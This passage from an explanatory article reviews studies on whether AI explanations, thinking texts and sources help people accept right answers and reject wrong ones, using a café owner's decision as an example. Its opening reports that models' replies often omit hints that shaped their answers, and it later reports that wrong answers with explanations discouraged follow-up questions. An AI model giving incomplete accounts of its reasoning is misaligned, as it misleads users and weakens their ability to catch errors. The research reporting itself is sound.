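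The size of the gap depends on the word lists. The list for the hint that the model had previously chosen an answer included "consistent", so a sentence like "this is consistent with option B" would count as acknowledging the hint. Thinking texts often run to thousands of tokens, so they have many more chances to match by accident than short replies do. The search also misses paraphrases in both texts. About 6.5% of the responses hit a length limit, which may have cut off part of the reply, though Young estimates that this added at most about three points to the 55.4%.

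Young found that two more careful methods of judging the thinking text, which gave overall rates of 82.6% and 69.7%, agreed in only 56.5% of cases on the professor hint. That is barely more than chance would produce given how often each method found an acknowledgement, so these methods don't settle the matter. The word search makes the professor hint appear the most openly acknowledged, with 58.8% of cases mentioning it in both texts, but a reply may include the word "professor" without telling the reader that the professor's view decided the answer.

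Young tested no closed models, so it is unknown how often the summaries that Claude and ChatGPT users see would keep such a mention.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

A reply that leaves out something that influenced the answer might still contain enough for a reader to notice that the answer is wrong. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues began by watching 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

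The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, including "Explain step by step" and "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 tasks and corrected a mistake in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. The sample is tiny, but of these studies, this one is the closest to what people do in a chat window.

Larger experiments give people prepared answers, some right and some wrong, and vary what accompanies them. A useful explanation should widen the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones:

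$$\text{gap}=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

An explanation that is merely persuasive raises both terms equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was right half the time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the AI's answers were again wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 people, who earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The gaps in the table are calculated from the two papers' figures.

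| Study | Shown with the answer | Accepted when right (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
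| Palod and colleagues | Thinking text | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the thinking text | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, by 11.0 points when it was right and 4.6 points when it was wrong. Based on those figures, explanations would raise people's accuracy whenever the assistant was right more than about 30% of the time.

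The harm is clearer in whether participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or sources, 65.3% did. When it gave an explanation, only 27.6% did, and participants were also more confident in their answers. An explanation for a wrong answer therefore makes people less likely to ask a question that could reveal the error.

Palod and colleagues conclude that thinking texts are persuasive without being informative, and that only arguments for and against the answer helped people tell right from wrong. Their figures don't really support this. People who read the thinking text accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and the gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as large as with the two-sided arguments. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance,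 and the paper's main results include no significance tests. People did accept wrong answers least often when they read the two-sided arguments, so these are worth trying when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, but only 56.5% of the thinking texts, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answer was fixed. Readers evidently can't judge reliably whether an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer.

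Smaller or less direct studies mostly find that explanations raise people's confidence or their reliance on the AI without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. Seeing the AI's answer made them more accurate, but then seeing an explanation raised only their confidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI but had no significant effect on accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about articles using one of three kinds of supporting information. Their accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 85.7% across the three kinds, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

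### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

A café owner often knows things that aren't in the prompt, such as the council's plan to close the street soon. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

The 752 participants predicted whether job candidates would be hired, based on ratings for education and experience. From the halfway point, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final prediction.

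| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI without the extra rating (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreed with the AI with the extra rating (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy gained from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People used what they knew, but less so when they could read the AI's reasoning. The loss was a modest two to three points. They had committed to their own answer before reading the reply, which is sensible but didn't fully prevent the loss. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

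The task had a known formula, and participants could not reply to the AI. An owner can write back, "The street will be closed until June," which uses that knowledge better than silently adjusting the model's advice.

### Errors that readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, looked at which flaws people notice. They showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

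| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error (%) |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 |
| Step missing | 39.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 |

Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they can notice a missing step only if they think of it themselves. Some may also have noticed the gap without considering it a "factual or logical error". Omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six models, so readers will meet them more often than the other flaws, which they are better at spotting.

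The question also prompted people to look for errors, which nothing in an ordinary chat does. They reported errors more often when the text used words like "might" and "perhaps" (50.4% of cases) than when it used words like "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%). People who missed an error agreed with the model's verdict about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

Hesitation in the thinking text may help readers for the same reason. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display thinking texts, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks. But the questions were easy to verify, and participants judged 89% to 94% of the answers correctly whichever display they saw.

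### Steps that can be checked

A reader can check a step if something other than the model's wording could show it to be wrong. For example, the reader can redo a calculation, open a cited report, or look up a named figure. A sentence such as "the location suits your brand" may be true, but the reader can only judge whether it sounds convincing.

Steps of the first kind help only if people check them. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants still agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

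The results for sources were similar. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the source itself may not explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also confirmed beforehand that the sources were real and relevant, which a user can't take for granted.

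Suppose a model recommends opening the second shop and gives these four reasons:

| Sentence in the reply | How the owner could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "120 customers a day at £6 each is £720." | Multiply | Whether 120 customers will come |
| "The council counted 4,000 people a day on Mill Street." | Open the council's figures | Whether those people would want to stop |
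| "About 3% of passers-by will come in." | Count passers-by and customers at the first shop | Whether the two streets are alike |
| "The street has the right feel for your brand." | No clear way | Whether it is true, and whether it matters |

The third sentence is the most worth checking because the £720 in takings is proportional to the percentage it gives. At 2%, the takings would be £480. The sentence also looks the least like a claim that needs a source.

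All four sentences could pass a check and the advice could still be bad, because none mentions that the new shop might take customers from the old one. To find gaps like that, the owner could give the reply to a second model, but the result would depend heavily on how the request was worded. When Park and colleagues had models check reasoning with a step missing, a general request to find errors caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that listed the possible types of error caught 79%, with no more false alarms. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions caught 90%, but it also led the models to object to half of the sound reasoning. The owner would have to dismiss some mistaken objections, which is easier than noticing the omission without help.
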